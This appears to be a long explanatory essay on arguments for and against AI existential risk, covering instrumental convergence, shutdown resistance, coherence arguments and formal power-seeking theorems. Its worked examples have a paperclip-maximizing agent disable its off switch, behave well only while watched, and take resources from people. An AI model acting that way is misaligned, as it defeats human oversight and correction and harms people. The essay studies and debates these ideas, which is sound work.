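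Häggström's reply is weaker as an account of what AI systems will be like. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximizer couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show that a real system would have a final goal in so strict a sense. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity", and he isn't sure that people have final goals at all. A machine with many vague, competing aims, as people have, might revise them a good deal, and neither paper establishes in which direction.

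### Knowing what people meant

Some critics think the machine in these scenarios contradicts itself. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, criticizes scenarios in which a superintelligence has the goal of making people happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, or to rewire their brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars. Such a machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities are uncertain and it has to cut its calculations short. Its programmers would also tell it that the drip plan resulted from a design error. Loosemore argues that to go ahead anyway, the machine would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they aren't. A longer version of the essay adds that such a machine would have ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development, and so would never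 have become superintelligent.

Pinker makes a similar charge in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he writes that the scenario needs an AI clever enough to rewire brains but "so imbecilic that it would wreak havoc" through simple misunderstandings. He argues that balancing conflicting goals and working out what a speaker means are part of intelligence, rather than extras that engineers might forget to install. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he calls a system that pursues paperclips and ignores everything else "artificially stupid".

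The standard reply, given earlier, is that a machine can understand an intention without caring about it. Suppose the machine's final goal is to raise dopamine levels in human brains. A sensible machine would check whether a drip would do this, since it might be wrong about that. It also correctly believes that the programmers never wanted a drip, but this belief conflicts with the plan only if the machine also has the goal of doing what the programmers want. Similarly, someone can learn that the taste for sugar evolved because it led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and still enjoy a doughnut without contradicting themselves.

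This also answers Loosemore's point about development. A machine with false beliefs about physics will keep failing at its tasks, so it or its makers will have reason to correct those beliefs. But a goal its makers didn't intend doesn't make the machine fail by its own standard, so greater intelligence won't correct the goal. The makers might, if they notice the problem in time.

Pinker's point about conflicting goals has the same problem. Balancing goals takes intelligence, but an agent whose only final goal is paperclips has no other final goal to balance against it. In the same essay, Pinker writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence" and that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". He means this as an argument against expecting AI to want power for its own sake, but it is very close to the orthogonality thesis and works just as well against expecting AI to want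 what people want. His separate objection that no technologically sophisticated society would build and empower such a machine is about likelihood, and it is more promising.

Loosemore has a better point about safeguards. He quotes Yudkowsky's worry that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. If the AI is supposed to check with the programmers before it acts, Loosemore asks, why would it rewire them before asking? That depends on how the check works. If the AI only has to increase satisfaction, rewiring does that, but if the programmers must approve every action, including rewiring, the AI can't rewire them without asking first.

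So a machine that understood what people mean, and had the goal of doing it, wouldn't put anyone on a drip against their will. The dispute is about how hard it is to give a machine that goal. Its makers have to start before it understands much, and by the time it does, it may already have a different goal and no reason to change it.

Loosemore thinks the danger is limited to one kind of design, in which explicit logic and a single numerical goal govern everything. He prefers systems that satisfy many weak constraints at once, as he thinks brains do. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are closer to his preferred design, so he was right to doubt that the logical kind would become highly capable first. But his preferred design does not rule out terrible goals. His examples of it working were the world's seven billion humans, and quite a few of them have had such goals.

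### Would a superintelligence discover what is good?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a superintelligence might discover that turning people into paperclips is wrong, much as it might discover a law of physics, and stop. Immanuel Kant held that more rational beings have better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it.

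Häggström thinks this is the most promising way for the critics to rescue their case, but says it requires three things. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn it, and any such agent that learns it must be compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three parts. If each had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all three being true would be one in eight. Häggström is sceptical of the combination, but concedes that if it were true, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail.

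Bostrom argues that even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty a full grasp requires. A moral realist could respond that a system better than people at everything would be better at ethics too. But the machine might become able to overpower people long before it reached that point, and understanding its mistake afterwards would do little to help them.

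Armstrong points out that the objection sounds plausible when phrased as all rational beings following the same morality, but ridiculous when phrased as all extremely efficient algorithms ending up doing the same task. He quotes an online commentator who wondered how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. The comparison is a little unfair, since a chess computer has only narrow intelligence. Armstrong's more serious argument is that designers with bad goals would try to stop their AI from becoming moral, and the objection holds only if all of them fail, even those who saw the change coming.

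Some philosophers have tried to derive morality from agency alone. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978). Roughly, Gewirth argued that every agent needs freedom and well-being to achieve anything, that it must therefore claim a right to them, and that consistency then requires it to grant every other agent the same right. A paperclip maximizer could accept that it needs freedom without claiming a right to it. It would prefer that nobody interfered with it, but it need not claim that anyone has a duty not to. If it claims no right for itself, consistency doesn't require it to grant one to others.

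A moral superintelligence might not spare us either. Müller and Cannon acknowledge some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, though they don't endorse that view. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point, in his 2014 book, that if the true morality were to produce as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence would have reason to convert all available matter, including human brains, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and almost everything else becomes hedonium.

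Häggström concludes that the possibility of the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. He also describes a middle position that came out of comments by Armstrong. An AI's goals might shift as it reflects, until they reach one of a limited number of stable points. Its makers then couldn't give it just any lasting goal, but they wouldn't have to rely on a single true morality either. They would need to find out which stable points people could live with and start the AI close enough to one of them.

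## Why would an AI with a harmless goal want resources and resist being switched off?

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. His example in a talk about the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot whose goal is to play chess. Unless its designers are very careful, he said, the robot will resist anyone who tries to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

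Nobody has to program a robot to resist being switched off. Omohundro later argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play chess once it is off. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to his friends.

Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in any sufficiently advanced system "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom, who built on his work, finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but they do it because trouble with the tax office would interfere with other things they want. Instrumental convergence, premise 4 of the argument, is the claim that a few instrumental goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many agents are likely to pursue them.

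### What a paperclip maximizer would want along the way

The paperclip maximizer values only paperclips, not its own existence. It still has reason enough to stay in operation, because it expects there to be more paperclips if it keeps working. Bostrom adds that the survival of a particular machine may hardly matter to software. If an exact copy were ready to take over, the maximizer could let someone switch off the original.

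The AI also has reason to keep its final goal, as Bostrom argued in 2003, since changing it would mean fewer paperclips. He thinks keeping its final goal matters even more to a software agent than survival does, though he allows exceptions. For instance, an agent whose trading partners could read its goals might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, because otherwise they wouldn't make deals with it.

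Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental reasoning doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. They think she makes no mistake by not pressing it, because she paints on the first day, and by the second, when she doesn't paint, she no longer wants a blue wall. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic replied that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and is giving up her only way to get one.

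The critic is right about a paperclip maximizer, because it also counts the paperclips that would exist after its goal changed. But an agent that judged each day by the goal it had that day would have no reason to protect its current goal. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that such an agent might immediately rewrite itself to want something very easy to achieve. Southan answered that the paper's claim is narrow, and that AIs might preserve their goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

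Greater intelligence would also help an AI make paperclips, since it could design better factories. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to study itself carefully before making changes, because an upgrade that subtly altered its goal would ruin its whole future by its current standards. Bostrom limits the claim to cases where the benefits of better thinking outweigh the resources it requires. For example, a sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. An AI with access to reliable expert advice might similarly have little use for more intelligence of its own.

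A paperclip maximizer would want resources because paperclips take matter and energy to make. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence calculating digits of pi would also want more than the computers it needs to run on, even if it had nobody to impress and so lacked the desire for status that often drives people to accumulate wealth. More computers would let it think faster and for longer, and it could use spare matter for backups and defences. If it could build space probes that copy themselves, a single launch would start the colonization of much of the observable universe. Expansion would then take so little effort that even an agent that cared only about its home planet might harvest other galaxies to protect it. Bostrom makes exceptions for agents without technology that makes expansion this easy and for those whose rivals have already taken everything.

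Little of this depends on the goal being paperclips. Arbital's *Convergent instrumental strategies* points out that a machine that maximized diamonds would probably want much the same things. To either machine, people would be both possible threats and usable material.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) objects that by this reasoning we should fear simple chess algorithms, whose goals mean nothing outside the positions they search. The goals of ordinary chess programs are limited in this way, as are those of the Go programs that Müller and Cannon discuss, but Omohundro's chess robot chooses actions in the world by predicting how they will help its chess.

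### A hundred days of paperclips

A small calculation shows where the motive to resist comes from and what removes it. Suppose an agent can make 1,000 paperclips a day for 100 days, but each night there is a 1% chance that someone switches it off for good. It is certain to work on the first day, has a 0.99 chance of working on the second, a 0.99² chance on the third, and so on. If it simply gets on with the job, it expects to make

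1,000 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹) ≈ 63,400 paperclips.

Alternatively, it can spend the first five days disabling the switch. It makes nothing in that time and runs the same risk each night. If it gets through the five nights, nobody can stop it for the remaining 95 days, so it expects

0.99⁵ × 95 × 1,000 ≈ 90,300 paperclips.

An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips will therefore disable the switch. The table shows how an agent's choice depends on what the agent cares about.

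| What the agent cares about | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it first | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total paperclips | 63,400 | 90,300 | Disables it |
| Total stamps, made at the same rate | 63,400 | 90,300 | Disables it |
| Total paperclips, minus 30,000 if it resists | 63,400 | 60,300 | Leaves it |
| Having made at least 1,000 paperclips | 100% chance | 95% chance | Leaves it |
| Having made at least 50,000 paperclips | 61% chance | 95% chance | Disables it |
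| Paperclips made in the first 39 days | 32,400 | 32,300 | Leaves it |

The agent would behave the same way if it made stamps instead of paperclips, which is a simple example of instrumental convergence. But it leaves the switch alone if its dislike of resisting is worth more than about 26,900 paperclips, the difference between the two totals. The dislike needed to stop it grows with the factory's output. An agent that could make 10,000 paperclips a day would gain about 269,000 by resisting, so a dislike worth 30,000 would no longer stop it.

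People can also change the agent's choice by watching it. If they noticed it tampering with the switch and the nightly risk rose to 8% during those five days, it would expect only about 62,600 paperclips from disabling the switch, fewer than from leaving it alone. It would then behave well only because it was being watched. Bostrom warns against relying on such behaviour. An agent that cooperates to serve its goal will stop as soon as it expects to do better by other means, and its earlier conduct may give no sign of this.

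The calculation assumes that the agent understands the switch, can disable it and cares only about paperclips. It also assumes that shutdown is random, like a power cut, so the agent cannot learn from the prospect of shutdown whether its paperclips are doing harm.

### From useful to catastrophic

To disable a switch is a long way from disempowering humanity. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

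- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose power permanently.

In stating his thesis, Bostrom moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit with the single word "implying". Thorstad thinks this step needs an argument. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Goal Realization is about single goals, while the agents in Goal Pursuit may have several and may refuse to sacrifice all the others to one of them.

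An argument that AIs will want some power doesn't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which depends on how much power they want. Thorstad wants to be paid each month, as most people do, but far fewer people seek great power at serious cost to others, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He attributes this partly to their poor chances of success, but also to most people finding the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

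The table contains similar gaps. The agent that dislikes resisting would make more paperclips if it disabled the switch, as Goal Realization predicts, but it leaves the switch alone. The agent that counts stamps disables the switch, which fits Goal Pursuit, but nothing in the example implies that it would go on to take over the world for more stamps.

A true paperclip maximizer has no scruples and always wants more paperclips, so it will try to disempower humanity if that would produce more of them than any alternative. Thorstad's strongest claim therefore holds for this AI by stipulation, and he can grant this while denying that the thought experiment shows much about AI in general. Defenders can reply that one sufficiently capable AI of this kind would be enough for a catastrophe, whatever most agents would do. That is true, but they would then need another reason to expect such an AI,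 because convergence was supposed to let us predict an AI's behaviour while knowing very little about its goals.

Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but thinks it may often fail to predict what an agent will do, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. He expects the claim to predict better when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which is far from the case in Thorstad's bank robbery example.

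### What a request to shut down tells the machine

In a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad applies the point about mixed goals to the off switch. If a machine's staying in operation would cause a catastrophe, a goal that includes human welfare will often count against the machine's survival. Such a catastrophe would also hinder many other final goals. A machine whose goal was to run the world's most popular restaurant, for example, would need customers.

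Thorstad also argues that an AI's preference about shutdown could depend on whether anyone has asked it to shut down. He gives the example of his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, and does if nobody objects. But the dog's preference changes when Thorstad asks him to drop it, and he drops it.

If the AI cares about people, a request to stop gives it two new reasons to do so. The request is evidence that carrying on may do serious harm, particularly if the person making it is alarmed. Carrying on would also defy that person's wishes, which the AI may dislike for its own sake. Thorstad finds the first reason in a line of research on machines that are uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as information about it.

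A pure paperclip maximizer, by contrast, would have more reason to resist if it learned from a request that the risk of shutdown had risen to 10% a night. It would expect about 10,000 paperclips from leaving the switch alone and 56,100 from disabling it. To predict resistance in general, one has to assume that AIs will care little about what people want, even when people say it emphatically. Thorstad objects that the argument depends mainly on this assumption, which needs its own defence. He grants that training an AI to always do what people want may be very hard, but argues that one that sometimes disobeys could still stop short of catastrophe, just as his dog often ignores him but isn't going to eat him.

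### Modest goals

Giving the agent a smaller target can remove its motive to resist being switched off, but a finite target isn't always enough. In the table, the agent with a target of 1,000 paperclips meets it on the first day and has no reason to disable the switch. With a target of 50,000, the agent has to survive 49 nights, and disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 61% to 95%. In this example, disabling the switch improves the agent's chance of success for any target from 7,000 to 95,000.

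Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, every extra day of operation helps an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, but seems to do nothing for an agent that wants 1,000 and already has them.

Bostrom argues in a footnote that even an agent with a limited final goal, such as making 32 paperclips, would keep acquiring resources. After making them, the agent can't be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it counts them again and checks that they meet the specifications. Each further test adds less certainty than the one before, but still adds some, so an expected-utility maximizer with no other goal will keep testing and acquiring resources to do so.

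Suppose the agent begins with a 1% chance of being wrong, and each test removes nine tenths of what remains. The first test raises its chance of being right by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. If the agent loses nothing by testing, it never stops. If it counts each test as a loss equal to a 0.05-point drop in its chance of success, it stops after two. Bostrom's reply assumes there is no such loss, as he acknowledges. It therefore shows that capping the number of paperclips doesn't by itself cap the agent's effort, but not that modest goals are useless. The designers would also have to make the agent care about the effort, or about the side effects of its tests.

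A deadline can have a similar effect to a small target. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. In the example, an agent that cares only about the first 39 days doesn't resist being switched off, because it wouldn't have time to make up for the five days it would lose by resisting. If it cares about 40 days or more, it does better by resisting. Grace notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so training AIs with very distant goals may not be very profitable. But such goals could also arise without anyone training for them, and even a deadline of a few years might give a fast system enough time to benefit from gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

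Another proposal is to replace maximizing with *satisficing*, which means accepting any option that is good enough. A satisficer with a target of 60,000 expected paperclips could leave the switch alone, since it would still expect 63,400. But it could also disable the switch and expect 90,300, and its choice might depend on which plan it considered first. If its target were 80,000, it would have to disable the switch. Satisficing removes the pressure to choose the most extreme plan but doesn't rule that plan out. Alexander Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports theorems that extend incentives to seek power from perfect maximizers to many other ways of making decisions.

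### Pseudo-agents

All these agents still compare plans by how well they serve some goal. Grace doubts that useful AI has to work like this. A system can tend to bring about some outcome in many circumstances without taking every opportunity to do so. She uses the term *pseudo-agent* for a system that pushes towards a goal without being a utility maximizer. Exact maximizing takes more computation than any physical machine could manage, so people and all real machines are pseudo-agents at best.

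Grace describes a rough spectrum with a thermostat at one end, followed perhaps by a thermostat that also works the windows. Much further along is a machine that keeps your room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing your culture and building a vast mining empire. Grace thinks people, who are somewhere in between, may not be very far along but are already enough like maximizers to be alarming.

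*Weak pseudo-agents*, as she calls them, are less like maximizers than people are. Her example is a machine made of a huge number of reflexes such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen reflexes, it could tidy a house reliably. But it doesn't search for new ways to tidy houses, so there is no reason to expect it to discover that a larger budget or a disabled switch would help.

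Grace thinks customers may prefer something closer to this. The worse a maximizer's side effects are, the less people will want to buy one, and employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. She imagines AI systems that try to make Walmart profitable by planning and forecasting like good managers, and never consider using nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because they weren't built to behave that way. She admits that customers may want AI systems with more agency than is best for society, since some of the harm falls on other people.

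In 2022, Grace guessed that the AI systems of the day were more like the reflex machine. That has become harder to say of AI agents that carry out long software projects, since they have to find another approach when the first one fails. Customers paid for this resourcefulness, which puts the agents further from the reflex machine on her spectrum. But most human employees are resourceful within a task without treating everything in the world as a resource for it, and an AI agent can be too. Nobody knows how far along the spectrum a system must be before it is dangerous, and Grace's main point is that this is an empirical question that the standard argument leaves out.

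### Does inconsistency cure itself?

According to *coherence arguments*, AIs that start out with mixed, vague or conflicting aims won't stay that way. Omohundro's version begins with someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person will travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. A rival who noticed could make money by selling them each leg of the journey.

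A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern connects this to maximizing expected utility. An agent's choices fit that pattern if and only if its preferences satisfy four conditions. Roughly, the agent can compare any two options (completeness), its preferences don't go round in circles (transitivity), mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which it prefers (independence), and no option is infinitely better or worse than another (continuity). Omohundro concludes that any agent that isn't an expected-utility maximizer is open to exploitation. Markets and evolution remove only the weaknesses that rivals are already exploiting, but he expects a self-improving AI to look for all its weaknesses and fix those that don't take too many resources to fix. Yudkowsky defends the general idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

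In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that no theorem proves what these arguments need. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes agents that meet the four conditions, but doesn't show what happens to agents that don't. Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose you can't decide between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer it. If the dollar doesn't change your mind, you have what he calls a *preferential gap*, and your preferences are incomplete.

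According to Thornley, a gap in your preferences doesn't have to make you exploitable. Suppose you have the egg and a dollar, and someone offers you the album for both. You have no preference either way, so you might accept. If they then offer you the egg alone for the album, you might accept again, and you would have the egg back but have lost a dollar. Thornley points out that nothing in your preferences requires you to make both trades. You can follow the rule of never choosing something you like less than an option you have already turned down. Having traded away the egg and a dollar, you would then refuse the egg alone. He argues that this rule protects an agent from every such trap without making it act against its preferences, provided that its firm preferences aren't circular and it can foresee the trades on offer.

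Completeness also matters to the case for the other three conditions, because Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*, the most extensive defence of all four, assumes it in arguing for the others, as Thornley notes. A follow-up essay, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states precisely the claim that any agent does best by acting as a utility maximizer and proves it false in general.

Thornley shows that a capable agent *could* keep incomplete preferences, which leaves open whether AIs will. There may still be some limited pressure towards coherence. Bostrom observes that an agent that doesn't expect to meet clever bookmakers, or simply refuses to bet, loses little by having some inconsistent beliefs and saves effort. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales has likewise argued that acting like a maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and small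 benefits.

Grace adds that attempts to repair inconsistent preferences may go wrong. She imagines a creature that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that its view of oranges and pears is inconsistent and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that most repairs would do better than this, but nobody has shown that they lead to anything like a single sensible goal.

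Training may put more pressure on an AI than the fear of exploitation does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, scores their actions with a numerical reward and so has an objective built in. But training doesn't always reward a sum of good outcomes. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers AIs with absolute constraints, which no quantity of paperclips could outweigh. It argues that coherence arguments don't establish that a sufficiently advanced AI would learn to drop these constraints, because those arguments assume a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes, and developers could train such an AI differently.

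Coherence alone wouldn't make an agent dangerous. Every agent in the table is a consistent expected-utility maximizer, including the one that leaves the switch alone because it dislikes resisting. If an AI with inconsistent preferences made them consistent, it might become that agent or one that wants only paperclips, depending on which of its aims were strongest. So coherence arguments weaken the hope that inconsistency will keep people safe, but they can't replace an argument about which goals AIs will have.

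Incomplete preferences might even be useful. Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures in which they run for the same length of time. In the paperclip example, such an agent would prefer some hundred-day futures to others, and some three-day futures to others, but would have no preference between running for three days and running for a hundred, so it would have no reason to spend five days disabling the switch. As Thorstad recounts, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents along these lines to collect coins in simple grid worlds. The agents learned to collect nearly as many coins as possible in the time they ran, and showed little tendency to run for longer.

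Thorstad objects that this training makes agents less useful. In one of his examples, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button to reach more coins, but an agent trained in the new way presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how strongly AIs would otherwise resist shutdown, which several researchers have tried to determine mathematically.

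## Does mathematics show that most goals lead to seeking power?

In the factory example, an agent that wanted stamps had the same reason to disable its off switch as one that wanted paperclips. Several researchers have proved more generally that, under certain conditions, staying on and keeping options open is the better strategy for most possible goals. Whether we can infer much about real AIs from this depends on how we count goals.

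### One outcome against many

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of n other outcomes. It ranks all n + 1 outcomes from best to worst, without ties, but nobody knows how. If every ranking is equally likely, the shutdown outcome comes first with probability 1/(n + 1). The chance that the agent does better by staying on is therefore

n/(n + 1).

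If every outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, the chance that it prefers to stay on is 50% with one alternative to shutdown, 90% with nine and 99% with ninety-nine. The agent stays on because its favourite outcome is probably one of the many that shutdown rules out, so it doesn't need to fear death or want power.

The result depends on treating all goals as equally likely. Developers don't choose an AI's ranking of outcomes at random, and they may well train it to accept shutdown. Suppose this training makes shutdown w times as likely to rank first as each of the n other outcomes. The chance that staying on is best then falls to n/(n + w). With nine alternatives and w = 81, it is only 10%. With 999 alternatives and the same w, it rises to 92.5%, because the number of other outcomes outweighs the effect of the training.

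But suppose training gives the agent a firm preference for accepting shutdown in 95% of cases, whatever the alternatives, and has no effect in the other 5%. The probability that staying on is best is then 0.05 × n/(n + 1), which stays below 5% however large n is. So even the effect of having more options depends on how training shapes goals, which we can't learn by counting rankings.

### Turner's theorems

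*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about agents that have no human traits. It responds to researchers who think people fear power-seeking AI only because they imagine it as human. The theorems use the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning. In this model, the world has a finite number of states, and the current state and the agent's action determine how likely each next state is. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, and reward at each step counts γ times as much as reward at the step before, where γ is between 0 and 1. A patient agent has a γ close to 1.

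Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which they measure by how well the agent could do on average across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over R of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can expect to collect from state s onwards if its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front converts the total into roughly the reward per step, which keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

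In the paper's main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right, and it can't reverse its choice. Each room has two places. In the right room, the agent can stay in either place for as long as it likes. In the left room, it can stay in one place but can only visit the other for a single step at a time. The figures below are for the case where each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that only its long-run average reward matters.

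| Move | What the agent can do for ever after | Power | Chance that this move is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Remain shut down | 1/2 | 24% |
| Go left | Stay in one place, or alternate between two | 7/12 | 29% |
| Go right | Stay in whichever of two places it prefers | 2/3 | 47% |

The powers are easy to check at the extremes, since 1/2 is the average of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and 2/3 is the average of the larger of two such numbers.

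The theorems don't require random rewards. They apply to any reward function and every way of reshuffling its numbers among the states. Turner and colleagues say that a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one you start with, the claim is true for at least as many of the reshuffled versions as its opposite is. "Most" can therefore mean half, though they also give conditions under which the claim must hold more often than its opposite for at least one starting function.

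Now let F(s) be the set of all the patterns of visits to states that the agent can bring about from s. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), after some pairs of states have traded places, then

POWER(s, γ) ≥ POWER(s′, γ) for most reward functions.

In words, states with more options have more power. The companion theorem is about actions. Suppose actions a and a′ lead to parts of the world that the agent can't reach in any other way, and the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′. Then

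P(a is optimal) ≥ P(a′ is optimal) for most reward functions,

where P reflects any uncertainty about the agent's reward. In words, keeping more options open tends to be the better choice.

The proof works by swapping the rewards of the two rooms. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to both places in the left room and 0 to everything else, so the agent should go left. After the swap, the agent should go right. Every reward function that favours left has a partner like this that favours right. Some reward functions that favour right have no such partner favouring left, because the right room has two places where the agent can stay and the left room has only one.

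Turner and colleagues also proved that, for any one state where a perfectly patient agent could stay forever, most reward functions favour ending up elsewhere. Shutdown is usually a single state of this kind in these models. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, moving into a ghost leads to one permanent "game over" screen, while other moves leave thousands of possibilities open. A patient agent should therefore avoid the ghost for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's score. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible".

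More power isn't always better for the agent. In another example from Turner and colleagues, one move leads towards three final states and has a power of 3/4, while the other leads to two of those three and has a power of 2/3. With random rewards, the move with less power is best two thirds of the time, because the other is a detour. They also caution that trained systems are rarely optimal, that most real tasks involve hidden information, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligence would seek power.

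In a 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They asked instead whether a decision procedure is *retargetable*, meaning roughly that changing its settings, such as its goal, can redirect it to other outcomes. One of their examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It picks B on five of its six settings without maximizing anything. A procedure that always picks A isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The same would be true of an AI that accepted shutdown whatever else it wanted, and of the successfully trained agents in the 95% example. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár built on the same model in a 2023 paper about trained agents.

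### A theorem about resources

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had proved a result about resources in 2015, and Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, examines their model in detail. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent adds up the value it sees in each. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it will take resources from it whenever this lets it do better elsewhere. If it does care, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference in value between the region's best and worst states.

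Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent gets a unit of energy by scrambling a 1 anywhere and can use that unit to turn a 0 into a 1 somewhere else. Suppose it values each 1 at 5 in its favourite region and at 2 in the region where people live. It then gains 3 each time it scrambles a 1 in the people's region to make one in its favourite region, so it does this even though it places some value on the people's region.

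Thorstad replies that the designers presumably choose these values. If they set the value of a 1 in the people's region at 10, the agent moves resources towards people instead. They might also limit how much the agent can gain from any one region, or forbid some exchanges altogether. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human preferences are too complicated, and too unlike the agent's, for such an extreme arrangement to suit us. That may be right, but it is an assumption about the agent's goals that their theorems don't support.

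### Tarsney's random agents

All of these theorems assume that the agent adds up value over time in a particular kind of world. Tarsney looked for a more general result. In his model, the agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy amounts to a *lottery*, which gives every outcome a probability. Roughly, an agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

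Tarsney represents ignorance about goals with *random agents*, expected-utility maximizers whose utilities come from some unknown probability distribution. He assumes only that the distribution treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities in advance, and gives zero probability to an agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

He then distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Suppose a random agent has two options, and one gives it more of something, such as power. That thing is *weakly* convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the option with more of it as the other option, *strictly* convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the option with more, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses that option with probability 1. Whether power meets any of these definitions depends on what "more power" means.

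| Notion of power | Option X gives more power than option Y if ... | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | X's lotteries extend beyond Y's in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X offers a copy of Y's lotteries with the outcomes relabelled, and others too | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | X's lotteries extend in every direction beyond a relabelled copy of Y's | Strict |

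Survival illustrates inclusion. By doing nothing, a surviving agent can usually get the same result as if it had been destroyed, and it can also do other things. An agent that likes what would happen without it could be indifferent to surviving, so convergence isn't absolute. With interiority, the agent can always improve on the best lottery in the smaller set of options by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

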